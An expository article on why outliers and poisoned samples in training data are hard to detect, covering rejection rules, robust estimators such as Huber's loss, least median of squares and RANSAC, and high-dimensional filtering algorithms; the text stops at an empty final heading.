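# Why outliers in training data are hard to detect, and what this means for building outlier-robust models

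## What outliers are and why defending against them is circular

An outlier is an observation that does not belong with the rest of a data set. Statisticians have studied outliers since the nineteenth century, because a few bad readings can distort an average. Machine-learning engineers face the same problem on a larger scale. A model learns its behaviour from its training data, which usually contains faulty readings and wrong labels, and occasionally samples that an attacker planted. Engineers want an outlier-robust model, one whose performance on clean data drops only slightly when part of its training data is bad.

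The obvious defence, finding bad samples and deleting them before training, works less well than one might expect. A detector needs a description of good data, which often has to come from the same data set that needs cleaning.

### Looking unusual and coming from elsewhere

"Outlier" can describe how a value looks or which process produced it, and much confusion comes from mixing the two meanings. Grubbs (1974), in *Procedures for Detecting Outlying Observations in Samples*, defined an outlier by its looks, as a value that "appears to deviate markedly from other members of the sample". He wrote that such a value may be an extreme case of ordinary variation, which the experimenter should keep, or it may come from a slip in the procedure or the recording and so belong to a different process. He added that an experimenter who knows the procedure went badly wrong should discard the reading "whether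 or not it agrees with the rest of the data".

Pictures of cats show why neither meaning implies the other. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) describes a hypothetical data set in which cats are the normal case. A LaPerm, a rare breed, looks unusual but is still a cat. A dog does not belong in the data set, but one with the right fur can be closer to some cat, pixel by pixel, than cats of different breeds are to one another. The same is true of text. A kettle review posted on a toaster's page reads like any other review, while a genuine toaster review written in verse looks like nothing else on the page.

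From here on, an "outlier" is a sample from a different process than the one the model should learn, whether or not it looks unusual. The dog and the kettle review are both outliers. An "inlier" is a sample from the process the model should learn, such as the LaPerm. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, also define outliers by their origin. Ruff and colleagues report a different usage, in which the dog is an "anomaly" and the LaPerm is the "outlier", but they drop the distinction because the methods for detecting the two are essentially the same. That decision is practical, but it points to a difficulty, which is that detectors measure how improbable a sample looks, while the engineer wants to know where it came from.

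### Four sources

Measurement error is the most familiar source of outliers. In *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026) list calibration errors and telemetry glitches among the accidental faults in security data. Wrong labels are a different problem because the sample itself may be ordinary. If someone labels a normal photograph of a cat as "dog", a detector that examines only the image cannot detect the error.

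In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately adds or alters training samples to change what a model learns, sometimes to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker can choose samples that look normal and still do damage. Suppose the inliers follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of a 10,000-sample data set consists of outliers scattered around a point two standard deviations above the mean. About one inlier in 22 lies at least two standard deviations from the mean in either direction, so a single outlier is unlikely to stand out. Together, the outliers move the average by 0.1, ten times the error expected from chance alone. Dong and colleagues consider this combination of harmless-looking individual samples and a large collective effect one of the main reasons outliers are hard to find.

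Rare valid examples are not outliers, but detectors tend to flag them too. Ruff and colleagues give the example of long-term cancer survivors, whose records may be the most informative in the data set. Masakuna and colleagues acknowledge that rare cases can carry useful information, but their method still removes them, on the assumption that anomalies in training data are harmful noise. That may be a sensible trade-off for an intrusion detector, but not for a model that should recognise every breed of cat.

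### Two models of contamination

To prove anything about outliers, researchers need a precise account of how outliers get into the data. The two standard accounts share one parameter, the contamination rate ε (epsilon), which is the fraction of the training set made up of outliers.

The milder account carries the name of the statistician Peter Huber. It treats every sample as a draw from the mixture

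(1 − ε)D + εN

where D is the distribution of inliers and N is the distribution of outliers. With probability 1 − ε a sample comes from D, and otherwise it comes from N. An adversary may choose N freely but cannot see which inliers turn up, and cannot take any away.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) defines a harsher model, called strong contamination. An adversary inspects n samples drawn from D, removes up to εn of them and puts arbitrary points in their place. The learning algorithm then receives the altered set, with no record of the changes. With 10,000 samples and ε = 0.01, the adversary could replace the 100 inliers that matter most for some question with 100 points chosen to fit the gaps. A defence that works under strong contamination also works under Huber's model, but the reverse isn't always true. Both contamination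 models keep ε below one half, because above that outliers could form the majority, and nothing in the data would show which process to learn.

Even in Huber's model, some error can remain no matter how much data is available. Diakonikolas and Kane consider a bell curve with known spread and unknown mean, and show that any method can err by an amount proportional to ε. Their argument uses two bell curves whose means differ by about that much. The adversary adds outliers to each curve where the other is higher, so that the two mixtures are identical. Someone who sees only the mixture cannot tell which curve is the clean one, so for some samples the data cannot determine whether they are outliers. Dong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that N differs enough from D for an exhaustive search over subsets to identify the outliers, at least roughly. Without that assumption, they argue,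 detection is not a meaningful problem.

### Scoring a detector

Three numbers describe how well a detector does. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of outliers that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of inliers that it flags by mistake. Precision is the share of flagged samples that really are outliers. The contamination rate ties them together:

precision = ε·TPR / (ε·TPR + (1 − ε)·FPR)

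where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates.

The formula implies that precision falls as outliers become scarcer. In a dataset of 100,000 samples with a contamination rate of 1%, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 900 of the 1,000 outliers, along with 4,950 inliers. Its precision is about 15%, so more than five in six of the deleted samples are inliers. At a contamination rate of 0.1%, the same detector's precision falls below 2%.

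Masakuna and colleagues consider their cleaner useful only if it keeps at least 90% of the inliers, which allows a false positive rate of up to 10%. At ε = 1%, a cleaner at that limit could catch every outlier and still delete about ten good samples for each one. Many of their tests used much more contaminated data (their heart recordings ranged from 7.2% to 41.2% contamination), where the same false positive rate deletes far fewer good samples per outlier.

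### The circularity

*Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (Olteanu, Rossi and Yger, 2023) adopts an older description of outlier detection as a "chicken-and-egg" problem. Knowing the true model of clean data would make the outliers easy to spot, and knowing which samples were outliers would make the model easy to fit, but in practice people know neither. This causes problems at three points: when the detector learns what is normal, when someone decides how much data to flag, and when someone tries to check the result.

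**The detector's parameters come from contaminated data.** Grubbs acknowledged that the tests of his day included the doubtful value in the calculation used to judge it. In one of his examples, nine of ten breaking strengths of copper wire lie between 568 and 584 pounds, and the tenth is 596. The mean of all ten is 575.2 and the standard deviation is 8.70, so 596 is 2.39 standard deviations above the mean. Without it, the other nine have a mean of 572.9 and a standard deviation of about 5.0, which puts 596 about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. Including the suspect value therefore nearly halves its score. Grubbs's critical values allow for this when there is one suspect, and his test still flags the reading. But several outliers together can stretch the standard deviation so far that none of them stands out, an effect called masking.

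Neural networks have the same weakness. Many detectors train a network to treat every training sample as normal and then flag whatever it handles badly. *Kurtosis-Guided Denoising Score Matching for Tabular Anomaly Detection* (2026) points out that if the training data contains outliers, the network learns to give them normal scores too. Letting the network filter its own data during training creates another problem, because whatever it currently rates as anomalous will look more anomalous at the next step. The paper instead filters the data with a second copy of the network that lags behind the first.

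**The threshold depends on ε, the unknown fraction of outliers.** Most detectors rank samples, and someone has to choose the cutoff. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to assume Huber's mixture and flag the εn samples with the highest scores. This requires a value for ε. Older tests have similar requirements. For example, the Tietjen–Moore test needs the exact number of suspected outliers in advance, according to the US standards institute NIST.

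Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022), in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, tried to estimate ε from the data. They ran ten detectors, clustered the samples by their ten scores and estimated how many of the highest-scoring clusters were anomalous. Over 22 data sets, their estimate missed the true rate by 0.026 on average, against 0.033 for the best of 21 alternatives. An error of 2.6 percentage points matters little if the true rate is 20%, but if the true rate is 1% and 3.6% of the data is flagged, about 72% of the deleted samples would be inliers, even with a perfect ranking. Perini and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate also rests on assumptions. Each cluster must be entirely normal or entirely anomalous, contamination must stay below a quarter, and the user must specify how likely it is that the data contains no anomalies, or a great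 many.

Masakuna and colleagues try to avoid needing ε. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each sample and rebuilds it, for only ten rounds, and record how erratically the quality of each reconstruction changes. They then pick out the erratic samples with an isolation forest, a standard detector that scores a sample by how few random cuts separate it from the others. But an isolation forest also needs a contamination rate, and estimates one internally if the user doesn't supply it, so the method still depends on the unknown quantity. As a result, it flags "anomalies" even in uncontaminated data and loses its effect when contamination is heavy.

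**Nobody can measure success without knowing which samples are bad.** All three of the numbers above require a list of the true outliers, and anyone who had that list would not need a detector. In *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) fitted 297 versions of eight detection algorithms to each of 39 data sets, then tested whether any of seven strategies could pick a good version without labels. None of the three strategies designed for this purpose did significantly better than random choice, even though one of them, which judges how cleanly a detector's scores split into two groups, was given the true number of outliers. The other four, which favour detectors that agree with one another, beat random choice but not an isolation forest with arbitrary settings. Agreement is weak evidence because detectors that learned from the same contaminated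 data can make the same mistake.

Researchers compute their published detection scores on labelled data in which they planted the outliers themselves, often by treating one class of images as normal and another as foreign. Olteanu and colleagues warn that repurposing data this way can bias the results. An engineer can infer fairly little from a high score on planted outliers about how well a method detects outliers that nobody planted. The engineer could test the finished model instead, but a fair test needs clean test data, which the engineer may not have either.

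### Ways out

The main attempts to break this circularity each add something that the contaminated data does not supply. The oldest is to estimate robustly first, using statistics that a minority of bad values cannot shift far, such as the median, and only then look for outliers. Another is to remove only the outliers that do harm, which Diakonikolas and Kane call "consequential outliers", and leave those whose effects cancel out. A third is to assume structure in the clean data, such as a limit on its spread. Diakonikolas and Kane show that robust estimation is impossible without some such assumption. Engineers can also use trusted data, either a few labelled outliers or a small set of samples that they assume to be clean. Or they can stop trying to identify outliers and limit every sample's influence on the model, although this also limits what the model learns from rare valid examples.

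## Rejection rules and robust estimators, up to the 1980s

Formal rules for discarding observations date from the mid-nineteenth century. Benjamin Peirce published one in 1852. His criterion rejects doubtful readings if keeping them makes the errors in the whole set less probable than dropping them does, after allowing for how rarely that many abnormal readings occur. William Chauvenet offered a simpler rule in 1863. It fits a bell curve using the mean and standard deviation of all n readings, then calculates the expected number of readings at least as far from the mean as the doubtful one. If that number is less than one half, the doubtful reading is discarded. With ten readings, the cutoff is 1.96 standard deviations. The three-sigma rule, which is still common, uses a cutoff of three standard deviations for any sample size.

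Such rules can reject good readings even when nothing is wrong. If the true mean and spread are known, ten clean readings have about a 40% chance of including at least one beyond Chauvenet's cutoff. Anscombe (1960), in *Rejection of Outliers*, argued that people had treated rejection rules as significance tests for a century, when they are insurance policies whose premium is the occasional loss of a good reading. Chauvenet's rule and the three-sigma rule give less protection than they appear to, because they include the suspect readings in the mean and standard deviation without adjusting their cutoffs for this. Grubbs's test also includes the suspect readings, but its cutoffs allow for it.

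### A ceiling on the z-score

A reading's z-score is its distance from the mean, counted in standard deviations. In a small sample no reading can have a large z-score, however wrong it is. To see why, take n readings of which n − 1 equal 0 and one equals x. The mean is x/n, so the odd reading lies x(n − 1)/n away from it. The squared deviations add up to

(n − 1)(x/n)² + (x(n − 1)/n)² = x²(n − 1)/n

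Dividing by n − 1 and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of x/√n. The z-score of the odd reading is therefore

z = (x(n − 1)/n) / (x/√n) = (n − 1)/√n

The x cancels, so a larger error does not raise the score. This score is the maximum, because any variation among the other readings would increase the standard deviation and lower the score.

For n = 10 the maximum z-score is 2.85, so the three-sigma rule can never flag anything in a sample of ten, even if one reading is wrong by a factor of a million. *Maximum Z Scores and Outliers* (Shiffler, 1988) pointed out that the same bound prevents a cutoff of four standard deviations from flagging anything in small data sets; by the formula, that cutoff needs at least 18 readings. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) gives a typical case, in which someone measures a length five times and records 6.31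 as 63.1. The wrong value has a z-score of 1.79, the maximum for a sample of five.

Chamness and Traylor (2016), in *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples*, encountered the limit on z-scores in a study of more than 600,000 disk drives. They compared each disk's activity with that of the other disks in its group of 14, and found that the z-scores stopped abruptly at 3.474. The team that supplied the data attributed this to physical constraints, but 3.474 is 13/√14, the largest z-score possible in a group of 14.

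### Masking and swamping

Several outliers together can hide even better than one. Consider ten readings of a quantity whose true value is about 10:

9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2, 100, 100

The mean is 28.0 and the standard deviation is 37.9, so each of the two bad readings has a z-score of about 1.9. The three-sigma rule keeps both, and Chauvenet's rule narrowly keeps them too. The bad readings mask each other. If one were 10 instead of 100, the other would have a z-score of about 2.85 and Chauvenet's rule would reject it.

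Chamness and Traylor extended the ceiling to samples with k outliers:

√((n − 1)(n − k)/(nk))

The proof assumes that the outliers all share one value; an outlier much larger than the others could score higher. For n = 10 and k = 2, the formula gives 1.90, as in the example. The disk groups could survive two failed disks but not three, yet three equally overworked disks in a group of 14 would each score at most 1.85.

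More data doesn't help if the number of outliers grows in proportion. When outliers at a single value make up a fraction ε of a large sample, their z-score is close to √((1 − ε)/ε), which equals 3 at ε = 10%. The three-sigma rule therefore misses identical outliers that make up a tenth or more of the data, at any sample size.

The median and the median absolute deviation (MAD) do far better on the same ten readings. The median is 10.05, and the MAD, which is the median distance of the readings from it, is 0.15. Statisticians multiply the MAD by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation on bell-curve data, which gives 0.222 here. Each bad reading lies about 400 scaled MADs from the median, and all the good readings lie within 1.2.

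Outliers can also make a detector flag inliers, which is called swamping. *Random Sample Consensus* (Fischler and Bolles, 1981) gives an example with seven points. Six of them, (0,0), (1,1), (2,2), (3,2), (3,3) and (4,4), lie close to a rising line, and the seventh, (10,2), is a gross error. A common procedure fits a line by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared residuals (the vertical distances between the points and the line). It then deletes the point with the largest residual, fits again, and stops when every remaining point is within a permitted distance of the line. Here the error at (10,2) pulls the line almost flat, so the procedure deletes three good points, first (4,4), then (3,3), then (0,0). It then stops with (10,2) still included, because all four remaining points are within the permitted distance of the final line.

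Bolles and Fischler (1981), in *A RANSAC-Based Approach to Model Fitting and Its Application to Finding Cylinders*, concede that this kind of deletion has been quite useful in practice when there are only a few gross errors. But *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes cases in which masking still interferes with the search for the small group of samples whose removal would change a result the most.

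### Estimating first, judging afterwards

Around 1960 statisticians began to reverse the order of work, estimating robustly first and looking for outliers afterwards.

John Tukey's 1960 survey of sampling from contaminated distributions helped motivate the change. Tukey considered samples in which most readings come from one bell curve and a few come from a wider one. Such contamination can be hard to see, but it changes which estimate is best. On clean bell-curve data, the median needs about 57% more readings to match the precision of the mean. If a tenth of the readings come from a bell curve three times as wide, the mean loses this advantage.

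Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter* (1964, reprinted 1992), looked for the best compromise between the mean and the median when the data is a contaminated bell curve. The mean is the value that minimises the sum of squared residuals, and the median minimises the sum of absolute residuals. Huber's loss treats small residuals in the first way and large ones in the second:

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c

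ρ(r) = c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c

Here r is the residual in units of a robust measure of spread, such as the scaled MAD, and c is a constant, usually around 1.5. A reading's influence on the estimate grows with the size of r up to c and then stays constant. For the ten readings above, the estimate is 10.08, while the mean is 28. Each reading of 100 has no more influence than a reading of 10.42 would, and replacing 100 with a million would not change the estimate.

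Huber's method can be used without deciding which readings are outliers. The Analytical Methods Committee of the Royal Society of Chemistry (1989), in *Robust Statistics*, recommended this approach to chemists as an alternative to rejection because it keeps outlying observations but gives them less weight. Classical statistical theory derived its results as if the assumed distribution were exactly right. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber with the first general mathematical definitions of a model that is only approximately right.

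### The breakdown point

The best-known measure of robustness is the breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced around 1970. It is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. A single bad reading can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero in large samples. The standard deviation has the same breakdown point, while the median and the MAD both have breakdown points of about 50%. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, points out that 50% is the most anyone can expect, because beyond it the outliers could form the majority.

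This accounts for the scores of 400 in the example. The z-score misses outliers when they inflate the mean and standard deviation, but a minority of outliers cannot inflate the median or the MAD without limit. The rule based on the median and MAD is still used to clean training data. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) flags a sample if its anomaly score exceeds the median of its group by more than four MADs. It flags at most 10% of any group, so some outliers remain in groups where they make up more than 10% of the samples.

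A high breakdown point protects an estimate from becoming arbitrarily wrong, but the estimate can still be badly wrong. The eight good readings from the example have a median of 10.0. An adversary has to replace four of them to move the median arbitrarily far, but only two to move it by 0.1. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, Ke and Avella Medina (2026) define an estimate's "threshold breakdown point" as the smallest fraction of the data that an adversary must replace to move the estimate by a chosen amount. For the median of these eight readings and a shift of 0.1, it is 25%. The paper also derives formulas for a family of estimates that includes Huber's.

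Robust scores also don't help detect outliers that lie among the inliers. In the earlier poisoning example, the median and MAD barely change, and outliers two standard deviations above the mean still score only about 2.

### Searching for the tightest half

Outliers are harder to handle when fitting a line than when estimating a centre. A point far out along the horizontal axis has leverage, meaning it can tilt the line towards itself and end up with a small residual. Huber's loss limits only the effect of large residuals, so it does not protect against such a point. Rousseeuw notes that the breakdown point of Huber's method for regression is zero, as it is for least squares.

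Rousseeuw's alternative, least median of squares, chooses the line that minimises the median of the squared residuals instead of their sum. It finds the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half the points and runs the line through the middle. The other points hardly affect the line, and the breakdown point is close to 50%.

Rousseeuw tested least median of squares on 30 good points generated from a line with slope 1 and intercept 2, plus a cluster of 20 bad points below and to the right. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47. Huber's method, and two refinements of it meant to limit leverage, gave almost the same wrong line. Least median of squares gave a slope of 0.97 and an intercept of 2.09. The largest residuals from the least-squares line belonged to good points, so anyone who used those residuals to find outliers would have deleted good data.

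The minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which dates from the same year, applies a similar idea to clouds of points in several dimensions. A covariance matrix records how widely each variable spreads and how the variables move together, and its determinant is small when the cloud is compact. The user chooses a number h between n/2 and n. The method looks for the h points whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and takes their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, rescaled to suit bell-curve data. It then scores every point x in the data set by its distance

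d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

which counts standard deviations while allowing for the shape of the cloud.

Rousseeuw and Hubert illustrate the method with the body and brain weights of 28 animal species, three of which are dinosaurs. The dinosaurs stretch the ellipse estimated from the ordinary mean and covariance so much that they fall near its edge. The MCD flags all three, but it also places humans and rhesus monkeys near the boundary, although both are good data. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) uses data on 59 Italian wines with 13 measured constituents. Ordinary distances flag none of them, while distances based on the MCD clearly flag seven.

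Both methods avoid part of the circularity because they don't start from an estimate based on all the data. They compare many possible subsets or lines and keep the one that describes a majority of the data most tightly. But without knowing which points are outliers, they must assume that the inliers form a majority and that the tightest half of the data consists mostly of inliers. The best choice of h also depends on the unknown contamination rate. For example, setting h to 75% of n protects against outliers only while they make up less than about a quarter of the data.

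Setting h near one half is the safest choice, but it throws away information if the data is mostly clean. Hubert and colleagues report that in two dimensions, the MCD's variance estimates are then only 6% as efficient as the ordinary ones, so they need about 17 times as much data for the same precision. Setting h to 75% raises the efficiency to 26%. Recomputing the estimates from all points within a cutoff distance raises the efficiency of the version with h near one half to 45.5%, though the usual cutoff often flags too many points. Least median of squares is also inefficient. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for least squares.

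### Fitting to random subsets

Computer vision researchers faced the same problem in the early 1980s. Their programs had to fit lines and surfaces to image features that other programs had often misidentified. Bolles and Fischler recognised that the problem was circular and called fitting the model and judging the points "impossible to separate".

Their method, random sample consensus (RANSAC), draws a random subset of points just large enough to determine a model, such as two for a line or three for a circle. It fits the model to that subset and counts how many other points lie within a set tolerance. If enough do, it fits a final model to all the points within tolerance. Otherwise it draws another subset. The seven points on which repeated deletion failed form only 21 pairs, so RANSAC easily finds the line through the six good points.

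A contaminated subset does no lasting harm, since few other points will fit its model. RANSAC can work even when most of the points are outliers, as long as the outliers don't fit a common model. Outliers that share a structure are more dangerous. Bolles and Fischler warn that points from separate surfaces can happen to line up on a false one, and advise setting the required number of fitting points high enough to exclude such accidents. The user must supply that number, along with the tolerance and the number of draws, and sensible values depend on how noisy and contaminated the data is.

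### The cost of a clean subset

The number of draws is where RANSAC runs into trouble with larger models. Let w be the fraction of inliers and s the number of points in each subset. A subset is clean with probability wˢ, so all of T independent draws contain at least one outlier with probability (1 − wˢ)ᵀ. To get at least one clean subset with probability z, Fischler and Bolles calculate that the user needs

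T = log(1 − z) / log(1 − wˢ)

For 99% confidence, the formula gives these numbers:

| Points per subset | Draws with 10% outliers | Draws with 30% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 161 |
| 20 | 36 | about 5,800 |
| 50 | about 890 | about 260 million |
| 100 | about 170,000 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ |

At a million draws per second, the last entry would take about 450 years.

An exact search for the MCD is no easier, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 30 wines out of 59. Hubert and colleagues describe an approximate algorithm, FastMCD, that avoids trying them all. It draws a small random subset, with one more point than there are dimensions, and computes its mean and covariance. It then selects the h points closest to that mean, recomputes both estimates from them, and repeats. The determinant never increases from one round to the next, but the process can stop at a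 solution that isn't the best one, so FastMCD tries many random starts. Small starting subsets are more likely to be free of outliers, but they have to grow with the number of dimensions. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend other methods above about 20 dimensions, and efficient algorithms with strong guarantees for many dimensions appeared only in 2016.

Most machine-learning models need far more than 100 examples. Even if only 1% of the data is outliers, a random subset of 1,000 examples is free of outliers only about once in 23,000 draws. An engineer who wanted 99% confidence of training on at least one clean subset would have to train more than 100,000 models.

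## Robust estimation in many dimensions without finding every outlier, from 2016

RANSAC and the minimum covariance determinant both search for a mostly clean subset of the data, which becomes infeasible as the number of dimensions grows. In 2016, two groups of computer scientists found algorithms that don't need this search. They can accurately estimate the average of contaminated data in thousands of dimensions in a reasonable time, even though they leave many of the outliers in the data.

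### Why single outliers do not stand out

Suppose each inlier consists of 10,000 independent measurements, each drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The small deviations in the 10,000 coordinates add up, so a typical inlier lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre. Nearly all inliers lie between 98 and 102 from it.

Now an adversary plants 5% of the data at the point (1, 1, …, 1). This point also lies 100 from the centre. Each of its coordinates is one standard deviation above the mean, and about a third of inlier values lie further than that from the mean. But the planted points all deviate in the same direction, so they move the average by 0.05 in every coordinate, a total distance of 0.05 × 100 = 5. With four million clean points, chance alone would move the average by only about 0.05 in total.

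A search for duplicates would expose these outliers, but the adversary could instead place each one 10 units along a shared direction and randomly in all others, at a total distance of 100 from the centre. Two such points are about 140.7 apart, which is within the usual range for two inliers (about 141.4, give or take 1). The average still moves by 0.5. Checking whether a point is extreme in some direction doesn't help, because every inlier is about 100 standard deviations from the centre in the direction that points to it.

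The median, which is reliable in one dimension, also fails here. With 5% of the data at (1, 1, …, 1), the median of each coordinate is off by only 0.066. Over 10,000 coordinates, these errors combine into a total error of 6.6, which is worse than that of the plain average. Diakonikolas and Kane show that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also have an error that grows with ε√d, where d is the number of dimensions. A generalisation of the median that John Tukey proposed in 1975 avoids this growth by considering the data from every direction, but no known algorithm computes it efficiently in many dimensions.

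### Looking for the shift

The planted points raise the variance along their shared direction to about 476, compared with 1 for clean data. The inliers contribute 0.95 of this, and the gap between the two groups contributes 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² = 475.

If a fraction ε of the data moves the average by δ in some direction, those points must lie δ/ε out in that direction on average. They add roughly ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. Outliers that shift the average a lot therefore also add a lot of variance in the same direction, and a computer can quickly find the direction of greatest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix. Outliers scattered in random directions may go undetected, but their effects on the average mostly cancel.

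Both groups built on this observation. In *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance*, Lai, Rao and Vempala (2016) point out that the direction of greatest variance can differ from the direction in which outliers shift the mean. An adversary can place a few outliers in balanced pairs, far from the centre on opposite sides, and put the rest at a single point in another direction. The pairs then determine the direction of greatest variance without moving the mean.

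The algorithm splits the directions into two halves by variance. In the half with less variance, the outliers cannot have moved the average far, so the algorithm accepts the ordinary average there. It then repeats this on the other half until one dimension remains, where it uses the median. For 10,000 dimensions, this takes about 14 rounds. The error grows with √log d, where d is the number of dimensions, while the error of the coordinate-wise median grows with √d. At 10,000 dimensions, these factors are about 3 and 100. Lai and his co-authors ran their program on 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

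*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019; first released in 2016) removed the dependence on dimension. It gave two algorithms. The first uses convex optimisation to weight the points so that no direction has too much variance. The second, called the filter, is faster and more common in practice.

### The filter, step by step

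For data whose clean variance is 1 in every direction, the filter works as follows:

1. Discard points that are obviously too far away, such as those much more than √d from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points, and find the direction v with the greatest variance.
3. If that variance is close to what clean data would have, stop and return the mean.
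4. Otherwise, score each point x by (v·(x − mean))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Remove points with the highest scores, and go back to step 2.

In the example with 5% of points at (1, 1, …, 1), one pass is enough. Along v, the planted points lie 95 units from the contaminated mean, while hardly any of 3.8 million inliers would lie more than about 10 units from it.

A more careful adversary might plant points only 4 units along v. This moves the mean by 0.2 and raises the variance to 1.71. In a set of four million points, a cutoff three units from the contaminated mean would remove all 200,000 outliers, along with about 12,000 inliers in the tails along v. The filter cannot avoid this because it detects only that the tails contain too many points, not which of those points are outliers.

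The algorithm can limit how many inliers it removes. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyse for bell-curve data, it removes the points beyond a cutoff, which it chooses so that more than four times as many points lie there as the tail of a bell curve should contain. As a result, fewer than a third of the points it removes are inliers.

If less is known about the tails, the algorithm can draw the cutoff at random between zero and the highest score, which makes a point's chance of removal proportional to its score. When the variance is too large, the outliers account for at least half of the total score, so on average each round removes at least as many outliers as inliers. Because the data contains only εn outliers, the algorithm is likely to remove at most a small multiple of εn inliers in total. Deleting the points with the largest residuals from a least-squares line, as in the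 seven-point example, does not limit swamping in this way.

### Why a small variance certifies the mean

The proof that the filter works rests on a property of the clean data called stability. A set S of clean points with true mean μ is (ε, δ)-stable if two conditions hold for every direction v (a vector of length 1) and every subset S′ that contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of S:

|average over S′ of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ

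|average over S′ of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε

The conditions mean that deleting any fraction ε of the clean data does not change its mean or variance much. They cover every large subset because a strong adversary can delete inliers as well as add outliers.

For a large sample from a bell curve and ε = 0.05, δ is about 0.11. Deleting the top 5% of the points along one direction moves the mean by 0.109, and deleting the 5% furthest from the centre lowers the variance from 1 to 0.76. Diakonikolas and Kane show that such data is stable with high probability when the number of samples is proportional to d/ε², which is four million in the running example.

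The paper's central lemma applies when an adversary replaces a fraction ε of the points in a stable set with stability parameter δ. If the altered data has variance at most 1 + λ in every direction, its mean is within a constant multiple of δ + √(ελ) of the true mean.

The proof is short. Split the altered data into the surviving inliers and the outliers, and let Δ be the distance between the means of these two groups. Along the line that joins the two means, the variance of the whole set is

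(1 − ε)·(variance of inliers) + ε·(variance of outliers) + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

This is at most 1 + λ by assumption. By stability, the inliers' variance is at least about 1, and the outliers' variance cannot be negative. The last term must therefore be small, so Δ is at most about √(λ/ε) + δ/ε, up to constants. The outliers shift the overall mean from the inliers' mean by εΔ, which is at most about √(ελ) + δ. The inliers' mean is within δ of the true mean, also by stability, and adding the two distances gives the result.

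With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.11, suppose the filter stops once the greatest variance is below 1 + 2δ²/ε, or about 1.48. By the calculation above, the error is then at most about 0.3, compared with 5 for the plain average in the first example. Points planted two units along v would raise the variance to 1.14, so the filter would keep them all. They would move the mean by 0.1, which is within the guarantee.

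This removes part of the circularity, because an engineer can compute the greatest variance from the contaminated data and use it to judge the mean without knowing which points are outliers. But the engineer must still know what the variance of clean data would be.

### How small the error can get

Some error is unavoidable even with unlimited data, because outliers can make two bell curves with different means indistinguishable. For ε = 0.05, the two means can be up to 0.13 apart, so any estimate must be off by at least 0.066 for one of the curves. In one dimension, the median's error never exceeds this in a large sample, so no method has a better guarantee. In 10,000 dimensions, the limit along any one direction is the same, but the coordinate-wise median can be off by a hundred times as much.

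The limit is higher if less is known about the inliers. Diakonikolas and Kane give the following rates, shown here without constant factors:

| Assumption about the inliers | Smallest possible error | ε = 5% | ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with known covariance | ε | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Known covariance, tails no heavier than a bell curve's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Known covariance, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.11 | 0.03 |
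| Variance of at most 1 in every direction | √ε | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Heavy tails raise the error because outliers can look like a genuine minority of the clean data. Suppose 95% of the points lie at 0 and 5% lie at 4.47. All the points could be clean, with a mean of 0.22 and a variance of 0.95. Or the clean data could lie entirely at 0, and the other 5% could be planted outliers. The clean data has a variance of at most 1 in both cases, so the points are equally consistent with a true mean of 0.22 and a true mean of 0.

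### What the engineer has to know

Clean data rarely has the same variance in every direction. In photographs, for example, overall brightness varies much more than most other features, so a filter that assumed a variance of 1 everywhere would flag very bright and very dark pictures as possible outliers. An engineer who knows the covariance of the clean data can solve this problem by whitening, which means rescaling the data so that every direction has variance 1.

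Diakonikolas, Kamath and their co-authors can estimate the covariance from the contaminated sample, but only if the clean data follows a bell curve. Their method works because the covariance of a bell curve also determines its fourth moments, and outliers that distort the covariance disturb these too. The number of samples needed grows with d²/ε², which is 40 billion for the running example.

In their experiments, Dong and colleagues use the simpler method of estimating the covariance from separate clean data. To find Wikipedia text mixed into a passage from a Sherlock Holmes novel, they whiten the data with another passage from the novel. For images with artificial dead pixels, they use about 5,000 fresh images from the same collection. They report that a rough estimate of the covariance is good enough, but an engineer without a clean sample would not have even a rough estimate.

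### Outliers in many directions at once

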